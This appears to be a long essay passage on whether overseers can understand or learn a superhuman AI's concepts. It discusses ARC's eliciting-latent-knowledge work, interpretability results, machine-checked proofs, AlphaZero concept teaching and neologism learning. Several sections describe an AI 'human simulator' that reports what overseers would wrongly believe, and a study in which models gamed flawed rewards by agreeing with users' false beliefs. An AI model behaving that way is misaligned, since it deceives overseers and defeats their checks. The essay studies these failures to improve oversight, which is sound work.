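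This assumes that a true match exists, and Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise account of why it should. It also assumes that people can recognise the match far more easily than they could have discovered the net.

People must also be able to tell the true match from a false one. Suppose someone proposes that the diamond is in the room whenever nodes 38 and 187 are equal, and this holds in hundreds of test cases. The two nodes might instead show whether the camera will display a diamond, which gives the same answer until someone tampers with the camera. The false match could seem just as convincing as the true one, in the way that Jan's counting agreed with Fran's until there were ten cookies.

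Feeling that something is obvious also isn't enough to specify what a computer should look for. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive. They don't expect people to have time to carry out this procedure, but hope to use it to define a training target. In 2021 they didn't have a description, so they still had the original problem of training a model to report what it knows. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, and found that none performed reliably well.

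### A worst case, not a forecast

The builder has to answer every counterexample, however unlikely, because a method that works on human-level AI systems might fail soon after and leave little time to find another. This is a sensible way to look for dependable methods, and Christiano gave roughly even odds in 2021 that one exists. But this approach doesn't show how often people would fall behind.

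Christiano and colleagues describe a case where people might keep up, in which an AI system replaces human physics with a deeper theory. They think science would be unusually likely to beat gradient descent there, because people could trace how the new structures produce the old ones. Maxwell and Kepler worked on problems of this kind. The objection is more convincing for messy knowledge that can't be summed up in a theory.

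The counterexample to using AI assistants also concerns teaching people *everything* the system knows. To judge the transistor attack, an overseer might need to learn about only one effect, which could take much less work. But it is hard to find out which piece of knowledge a plan depends on when the system hasn't revealed it.

Some recent evidence comes from *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026), which compared two ways for a language model to learn from rewards. In one, reinforcement learning changed the numbers inside the model. In the other, a second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions in English, so people could read what it had learned. A commenter noted that the work strongly resembles imitative generalization.

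The three tasks had deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model could score well by agreeing with the false beliefs of users who seemed trusting. The instructions usually described such tricks openly. But in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the rewriting model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap.

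This weakly supports the idea that knowledge people can read is harder to acquire. The rewriting method makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so a better search method might do as well as reinforcement learning. The tasks also involved familiar ideas such as trust and flattery, so the results don't show how hard it would be to put a new concept into words.

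In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) now bets that explaining a surprising result need not be much harder than finding it, which he thinks ARC's plan depends on. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and have reliably been able to explain them. He hopes that gradient descent could likewise find explanations for the neural networks it produces, but puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

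He is also more worried about time than the phrase "a mere few years" suggests. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for keeping AI under control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects that people could delay dangerous systems by months or years, but thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. People might also struggle to understand an AI system's solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust and use them.

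The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan doesn't require people to understand the explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes software that would record structure as it forms in a network during training and use it to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate, and ARC hopes the overhead would be manageable.

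So far the researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network with less computation than running it on random inputs, at least for networks whose internal numbers are random. They don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case where training has added structure. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good, and one researcher there calls this the most neglected part of the work.

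## The view that overseers do not need the machine's concepts

Under ARC's plan, overseers would benefit from knowledge they don't share, as people do all the time. A patient who asks a pharmacist whether a medicine will make them sleepy gets a useful answer without learning any chemistry. If overseers could question AI systems in the same way, the difficulty of teaching overseers new concepts might not matter much.

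### Asking in human terms

The best argument for simply asking the AI system, which extends Cotra's point about the stolen diamond, is that events people can't understand seem to do harm only through effects they can understand. For example, an AI system might release machines too small for anyone to detect, which slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains so that they choose to make more paperclips. People might be unable to describe these machines, but they could still ask whether anything was steering their choices, and a truthful "yes" would be enough for them to object.

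The hard part is getting a truthful answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a model might learn to answer when developers train it on questions about the vault. A *direct translator* answers honestly, by putting the system's knowledge into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

Let *s* be the state of the vault as the system represents it, and *c*(*s*) the same state described in human concepts. Let *v* be the video, and *h*(*v*) what a person would conclude from watching it. For a question *q*, the two models give:

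- honest translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*s*))
- human simulator: Answer(*q*, *h*(*v*))

Developers train the model on clips that people have labelled. The table shows what happens when the question is whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happened | Person's label | Honest translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed where it was | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | no | no | no |
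| The transistor attack removed it, and the camera still shows it | yes | no | yes |

In the first two cases, people can check the answer and the two models score equally well, so adding more clips like these would not distinguish them. If a clip of the transistor attack gets into the training data, the person labels it wrongly and the honest translator is penalized for its correct answer.

The human simulator may also be easier to learn. It needs a good model of how people interpret video, which a capable system may already have. The honest translator needs *c*, the rule that connects the machine's concepts with human ones, and this could be very complicated. Nobody has shown which is simpler in practice.

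Telling the system to report what is *actually* there may not help. The researcher Leo Gao, in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, imagines a room containing a person and a computer that predicts a camera's view by simulating every molecule. The person understands that you want to know what is really going on, but still has to work out which molecules make up a diamond. A network has to do the same, and if nothing in its training required an honest translation into human concepts, it may not have learned how to produce one.

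Gao also reports a more hopeful argument from the researcher Collin Burns. Suppose someone had a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Only an honest model would match the whole list, so a fairly short list would be enough to identify it. Gao replies that a short description can hide a huge amount of computation, so training might still fail to find the model it describes.

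Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Burns's example, in November 2026. But most mathematicians had long expected it to be true, so a human simulator could have given the same answer. A useful list would need questions that people had got wrong, about cameras and diamonds as well as mathematics, since a model might be honest about one subject and not the other.

An honest system might also be unable to report everything that matters. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers found that its Claude model has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, in addition to much more automatic processing (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of the team's papers). If a plan depended on the automatic processing, Claude might leave that part out of an answer without intending to deceive. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities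 update*, adds that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Humans who serve ants

Even a perfectly honest translator can only pass on what fits into human concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to show how much this could leave out. He can't give an example of something no human could think of, so he writes seven short memoirs by imagined humans who do what ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it.

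In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They are much better at both than ants are, but they have never studied anything else. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know why and keep building bridges.

The fourth memoir is the closest to the case of an overseer with an honest translator. Its humans may study whatever they like, but they can't act beyond telling the ants what they have learned. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus spreads through the colonies. In the fifth memoir, the humans may also take actions that the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal medicine, and many colonies collapse.

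The ants have a good reason to forbid unfamiliar actions. The humans in the second memoir are free to do anything they want, and they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they farm anteaters across a large part of the land and release them beside the ants, where some eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants couldn't have predicted the farms and couldn't understand them afterwards. A rule against unfamiliar actions prevents the farms, but it also forbids the medicine. The ants would need to understand something about disease and farming to allow the medicine and refuse the farms.

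Unlike ants, someone who had never heard of germs could still ask, "Will this powder stop my family from dying?", and understand the answer, so the ants' losses look worse than ours would be. Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have a less extreme AI in mind, whose decisions people could still usefully judge with enough effort and help. He doubts that this will always hold, and mentions that physicists have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of quantum physics in a century. But physicists can calculate with quantum theory and test its predictions, so a concept can be very useful to people who can't picture it.

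He also allows that people might forgo some benefits to keep to plans they can follow. That is reasonable when the benefit is a slightly better bridge, but much less attractive when it is a cure for a disease.

### Concepts that machines may already share with people

Translation would be easier if capable systems ended up with human concepts anyway. The argument for natural abstractions starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference a short distance away. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, but you need only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict whether it will burst a balloon, because the effects of individual molecules average out. Any person or machine with limited memory has a reason to keep the few quantities that matter and ignore everything else. The same reasoning suggests that people and machines will both have some notion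 of trees and diamonds, because a tree's species and height predict far more about it than the position of any one cell.

This reasoning depends on the learner's limits. A machine with unlimited computing power could track every particle and would not need the concept of a tree. No real machine can do that, but one more powerful than a person doesn't have to summarise as much as we do, and it may summarise differently. Gao expects a system's ontology to move further from ours as its abilities surpass ours.

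Gao's other doubt is about which concept the machine would share. People decide whether something is a tree by looking at it, and a good papier-mâché tree will fool them. A system that learns to predict people is likely to learn the test they use, mistakes included. What people mean by "tree" is closer to the answer they would give after years of studying biology, but that answer is less useful for predicting what they will say today, and their studies might never settle on one. A sizeable part of Gao's remaining optimism rests on the chance that the machine has the concept "actually a tree" for its own purposes. In the discussion of the essay, Gao agreed that the ordinary, foolable concept might be good enough for a system with limited abilities.

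Researchers can test some of this by looking inside networks. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that outputs a single number, and researchers can look for the text that makes the number large. The standard view in 2023, expressed in Anthropic (2023), was that the neuron is an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Most researchers attributed this to *superposition*, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

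Several results from 2026 are more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's workings takes about as few neurons as it takes features from a second network trained to untangle the first. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%.

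Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things make sense once you know their history. Cammarata describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

His colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they gave to another model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers also found some neurons that really do mix unrelated jobs.

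*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. In the companion study, *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

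A model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to process each word or part of a word with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can hold 286,000 neurons in mind at once, even if each stands for something familiar, and a combination of them could easily be a concept that no person has. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that we also don't know whether the findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

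All of this is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it looks. Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect them to have some human concepts. A system that learned from protein data or camera footage might have far fewer. Researchers also describe neurons in English, so they might give a neuron whose concept has no English name the name of the nearest familiar one. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without studying human games. It had patterns that strong players lacked, which is evidence against complete convergence even in a game with simple rules.

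### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people have begun to accept machine-made results they can't explain. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the hypothesis is that all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

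On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. There was no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the proof's length as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Alpöge said that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

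A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check does not require understanding why the proof works. Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, so checkers written by other people also matter. Several of these checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, and within a day the volunteers who maintain Lean's main library announced their "full confidence" in it, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported.

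The theorem holds, and anyone can now rely on it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the proof through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". An overseer could correctly decide whether to accept the result without any of the concepts that Claude used to find it.

Overseers would still need to understand the statement being proved. Buzzard warns about this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But the code refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. Accidentally adding a condition that no numbers meet could do more damage,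 because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof that established nothing of interest.

Alpöge's proof avoids this danger because it ends in a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. This result is less secure because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

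A computer may also have checked less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

In December OpenAI released papers about shapes that match a four-dimensional sphere in one sense but not in another. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such shape exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

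Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone who read the written proof to learn why the theorem is true might therefore be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

### Tasks with something to check

Some other tasks can be specified clearly in terms people understand. A program that sorts a list is correct if its output has the same items in the right order, and you can check that without knowing how the program works. AlphaGo's 37th move puzzled experts, but anyone who knew the rules of Go could see who won the game. Biologists can compare AlphaFold's predicted shape for a protein with a measured one.

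Checking a result afterwards is safe only if people can tolerate a bad one. Losing a game of Go does no harm, but an overseer may have to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. A proof made in advance would be better, and programmers can sometimes prove that software will never do a particular thing, such as make a payment without approval.

The vault example shows the limit of this approach. Mathlib has no definition of a diamond, and nobody knows how to write one that covers every way a diamond could be swapped, moved or destroyed. Engineers might instead prove that the camera's software always displays what the lens records. Their proof would have to assume that the memory chips keep whatever the software stores in them. The transistor attack makes that assumption false, so the diamond could be gone even though the proof is valid.

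Most of what people want from AI systems is further from mathematics than that. People have no agreed definition of a good medical plan, an honest report or a fair policy. They can write down some requirements for each, but a system could meet all of them and still do something terrible that nobody had thought to forbid.

Overseers could also let other AI systems do the checking, and accept their results much as mathematicians accept Lean's. This can work very well when a person can confirm what those systems find, as a mathematician can examine a gap in a proof once someone has pointed to it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had already spent months on it. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil announced that readers had used AI models to find problems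 in the proof.

But an AI assistant is another trained network, not a small program with fixed rules, so it may share the blind spots of the system it checks and may itself be a human simulator. Someone also has to tell it what to look for. An assistant that breaks "Is this plan safe?" into a thousand smaller questions has to work from some idea of safety, and if that idea leaves out the transistor effect, every answer could be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

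### When someone has to learn the concept

Sometimes the statement being proved contains the new concept. Suppose a system proves that its design for a power grid is "stable", using a 5,000-line definition of stability that it invented. Lean can confirm that the design meets this definition, but an overseer would have to learn what the definition means to find out whether the property is worth having.

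Familiar words can also blur distinctions that matter. A child who can't yet tell weight from density might ask which of two blocks is heavier and be told, truthfully, that they weigh the same, even though one will sink and the other will float. The child could ask about sinking instead, if it occurred to them, but they would have to ask again for every block and every liquid. Someone who understands density can see which questions matter. An overseer who knows only that a plan will have some effects they can describe is in the child's position, and may never ask the right question even if the system answers every question honestly.

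Asking the machine questions may still depend on some people learning its concepts. The honest translator lost marks in the table because a person mislabelled the transistor attack. If a few people learned enough physics to recognise the attack, they could label such clips correctly, and training would no longer reward the human simulator for repeating that mistake. The other overseers could then ask their questions in ordinary words.

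Learning is hardest to avoid when people have to decide whether they want something new. In Conitzer's last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some of them into space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The ants have no opinion about this, and Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what they would prefer, because an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature. People faced with an equally strange offer could ask for a translation, but "You would like it" only predicts their reaction. They would have to understand the offer to judge it for themselves.

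## Experiments in teaching people a machine's concepts

The most thorough attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't seem to have, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

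In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the study, Kim (2023) explains why chess was a good choice. Chess has clear winners and reliable ratings, whereas in medicine good doctors disagree, so it is hard to say who knows most or whether they have learned something new. A chess player who has learned something should also start choosing different moves. In addition, AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself.

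### How the researchers found something to teach

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses the network to explore possible sequences of moves and selects one, leaving a record of the selected sequence and the rejected ones.

For every position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, *v*, that gives each activation a weight. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for the position. They wanted positions in the chosen sequence to score higher than positions at the same step of the rejected ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they wanted the reverse. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which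 makes most of the weights zero and removes irrelevant detail.

The researchers treat each such list as a concept. Geometrically, the list is a direction in the space of possible activations. Earlier work on many networks supports the idea that concepts correspond to directions, but this method would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

The researchers concentrated on two late layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. In one of these layers, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The researchers also started from positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. Any idea behind the disagreement had probably appeared late in training and was unlikely to be simple.

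Many of the resulting candidates were familiar chess ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. That network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

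The second filter was novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's activations for human games, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and another from its activations for AlphaZero's games, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. They then tried to rebuild *v* by adding together different amounts of the first *k* patterns in each set:

novelty = min over β of ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

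The first term is the smallest possible error when rebuilding the concept from the human patterns, where βᵢ is the amount of each pattern. The second is the same for AlphaZero's patterns, with amounts γᵢ. The score is positive if the concept can be rebuilt with less error from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

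The grandmasters therefore studied ideas that a machine had already learned from examples. Their results can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, and it could be small.

### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title, in classical chess, blitz or women's chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round.

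1. The grandmaster chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down their reasoning.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the sequences of moves that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third rounds. They gave the grandmasters no explanations and never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

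In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. White loses a move this way, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. This leaves White better off if the pawn has advanced, but in a losing position otherwise. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first round and two in the last.

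The table shows how many puzzles each grandmaster solved.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The percentages match those in the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), except that the preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version also gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles but not the 15 in its table.

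All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and the fourth solved only one more. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If studying AlphaZero's lines had made no difference, and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would still be rises about once in 18 attempts.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the 13 results behind that average (8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles) can't have a standard error below about 0.30. The gain is probably still more than luck, though the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

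The cause of the gain is less clear, because the study reports no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up, the later puzzles happened to be easier, or they had seen what sort of answer the researchers were looking for. Schut and colleagues accept that the second round may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players this strong already do so routinely, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out priming. As a control, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison with their student networks, but grandmasters are hard to recruit.

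Nobody tested the players again weeks later, so we don't know whether they remembered what they had learned. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found an equally good alternative would have got no credit. The scores may also understate what some players saw. The preprint reports cases of "overthinking", in which a player named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

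According to Kim, coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing. The gain from a short course is therefore impressive if the players learned the concepts, but its speed is also a reason to suspect that they learned something easier, such as a feel for which moves the program tends to play. Kim adds that the experts never learned some of the concepts. The sizes of the four players' sets add up to the 13 concepts tested, so each of those failures probably involved only one player.

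### New concepts or new uses of old ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for a task. This definition is much broader than one limited to concepts that let people think what they couldn't think before. They also say a machine might play better than people because it has knowledge people lack or because it reasons in new ways with knowledge people have. They deliberately count both as superhuman knowledge, so their experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

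The puzzle with the bishop seems to combine familiar ideas in a new way. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, exposing a king and sacrificing a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. Human players usually give up a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, while AlphaZero did it for a lasting advantage. The grandmasters could follow the plan once they saw it. One called the idea behind another puzzle useful but "not natural", which suggests that habit had kept them from considering it.

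The researchers describe other differences of emphasis. AlphaZero puts less weight on the number and value of the pieces, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side. Players could describe these preferences in their existing vocabulary. This resembles what Clatterbuck and Gentry call modest concept learning, in which a new concept consists of familiar parts.

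But these descriptions may not fully capture AlphaZero's concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the positions illustrating the bishop concept have in common. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many good chess moves. They also found links between it and concepts that already have names, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these don't define it either. The grandmaster who went from solving none of these puzzles to solving two might have grasped a pattern that nobody can yet put into words, or might have learned a few useful tricks.

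The novelty score isn't enough to settle this, because it compares AlphaZero's games with the games people have played. An idea that players understand but rarely dare to use would therefore count as new. The score also relies on AlphaZero's own network to represent the human games, and those representations may leave out distinctions that matter only to people.

Other studies suggest that chess programs share some concepts with people but not all. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early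 layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar concepts, or the same ones in a form that is harder to detect.

### What happened to Go players

Go provides a much larger record of people learning from a machine, though nobody designed it as an experiment. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, other very strong programs became widely available, and professionals could study with them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. The study found that players made significantly better decisions once such programs existed. Players also more often made moves nobody had made before, and these new moves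 became associated with better decisions.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues on how quickly players' moves improved after a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality had been fairly stable until then. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

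The same review describes a natural experiment on Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new program. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers are closer to a control group than anything in the chess study, so the programs probably caused much of the improvement. Soldiers might also have had less time to practise, which could explain part of the difference.

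Better moves don't show that the players had learned new concepts, because they could have copied the program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, and suggests copying as a possible reason. Go players do change their moves because of an authority's opinion. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how the great player Go Seigen criticised an eighth move in 1996. The move had a respectable record, but it disappeared from professional games shortly afterwards.

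A player can memorise an opening and play it without knowing why it works. Positions later in the game rarely repeat exactly, so a player who makes better moves there has probably learned something more general. Beheim studied only openings, in over 118,000 games going back to 1600, and found that AI had only a "modest, short-lived" effect on which opening moves people chose. He takes this as a sign that human and machine play were converging. His finding doesn't conflict with Shin and colleagues' results, since players could improve a great deal after the first few moves.

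AlphaGo's 37th move, the most famous machine move in Go, first drew attention to machine concepts and is still hard to learn from. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Kim said in 2023 that people could perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but didn't know how to generalise it. So professionals had become measurably better at Go without working out the concept, if there is one, behind it.

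### A new word for a machine's idea

People usually invent a word for an idea they need to mention often. The Korean word *jeong*, for example, refers to a kind of affection that only develops over time, and takes some effort to explain in English. In their paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will also need new words for machine concepts, because old words can mislead. For example, in 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. An invented name would have reminded researchers that the model's concept of sentiment was probably different from theirs.

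*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A language model turns each word it reads into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method adds one new embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

1. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary, starting with the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate".
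2. They collect questions that end with a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and pair them with answers that illustrate a concept, such as answers one sentence long.
3. They use gradient descent to adjust the new embedding until the word makes the model produce answers of that kind. They freeze the rest of the model, so it behaves as before whenever nobody uses the word.
4. They ask the model what the word means, which they call *self-verbalization*.
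5. They replace the word with the model's definition and check whether the answers change in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

They tried this with seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. For each concept, they measured how far the model's answers moved from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. The new words closed 92% of this gap on average. Paragraph-long definitions closed 83%, but the first one-word synonym the model gave closed only 25%.

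The definitions could be perceptive. The researchers had trained one word on deliberately wrong answers, and the model described such answers as "like a digital shrug". Its training included examples of these answers but no description of what they had in common.

One of the stranger synonyms was "lack", which the model gave for the word it had learned from one-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that the researchers at first took this for a failure. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and told the cook to repeat. The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never had the training, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

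Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it means brevity to these models but not to people. They relied on their own sense of English to judge what the word means to people and report no test with others, though few English speakers would disagree. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain why they share the association.

Definitions that look right to a person can also fail. For a word trained on long answers, the model's synonyms included "detailed" and "lengthy". Asking for a "lengthy" answer closed only 13% of the gap, and asking for a "detailed" one made answers slightly shorter. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer, by contrast, made the model flatter the user. An overseer who accepted a definition because it sounded sensible could be wrong about what the model had learned. Plug-in evaluation catches this kind of mistake, but it tests only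 whether a model responds to the definition as expected, so "lack" passes even though it would mislead anyone who read it.

Gemini wrote the longer definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the new word. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini based the definition on the overuse of "like" in the answers, rather than on Gemma's descriptions of the word.

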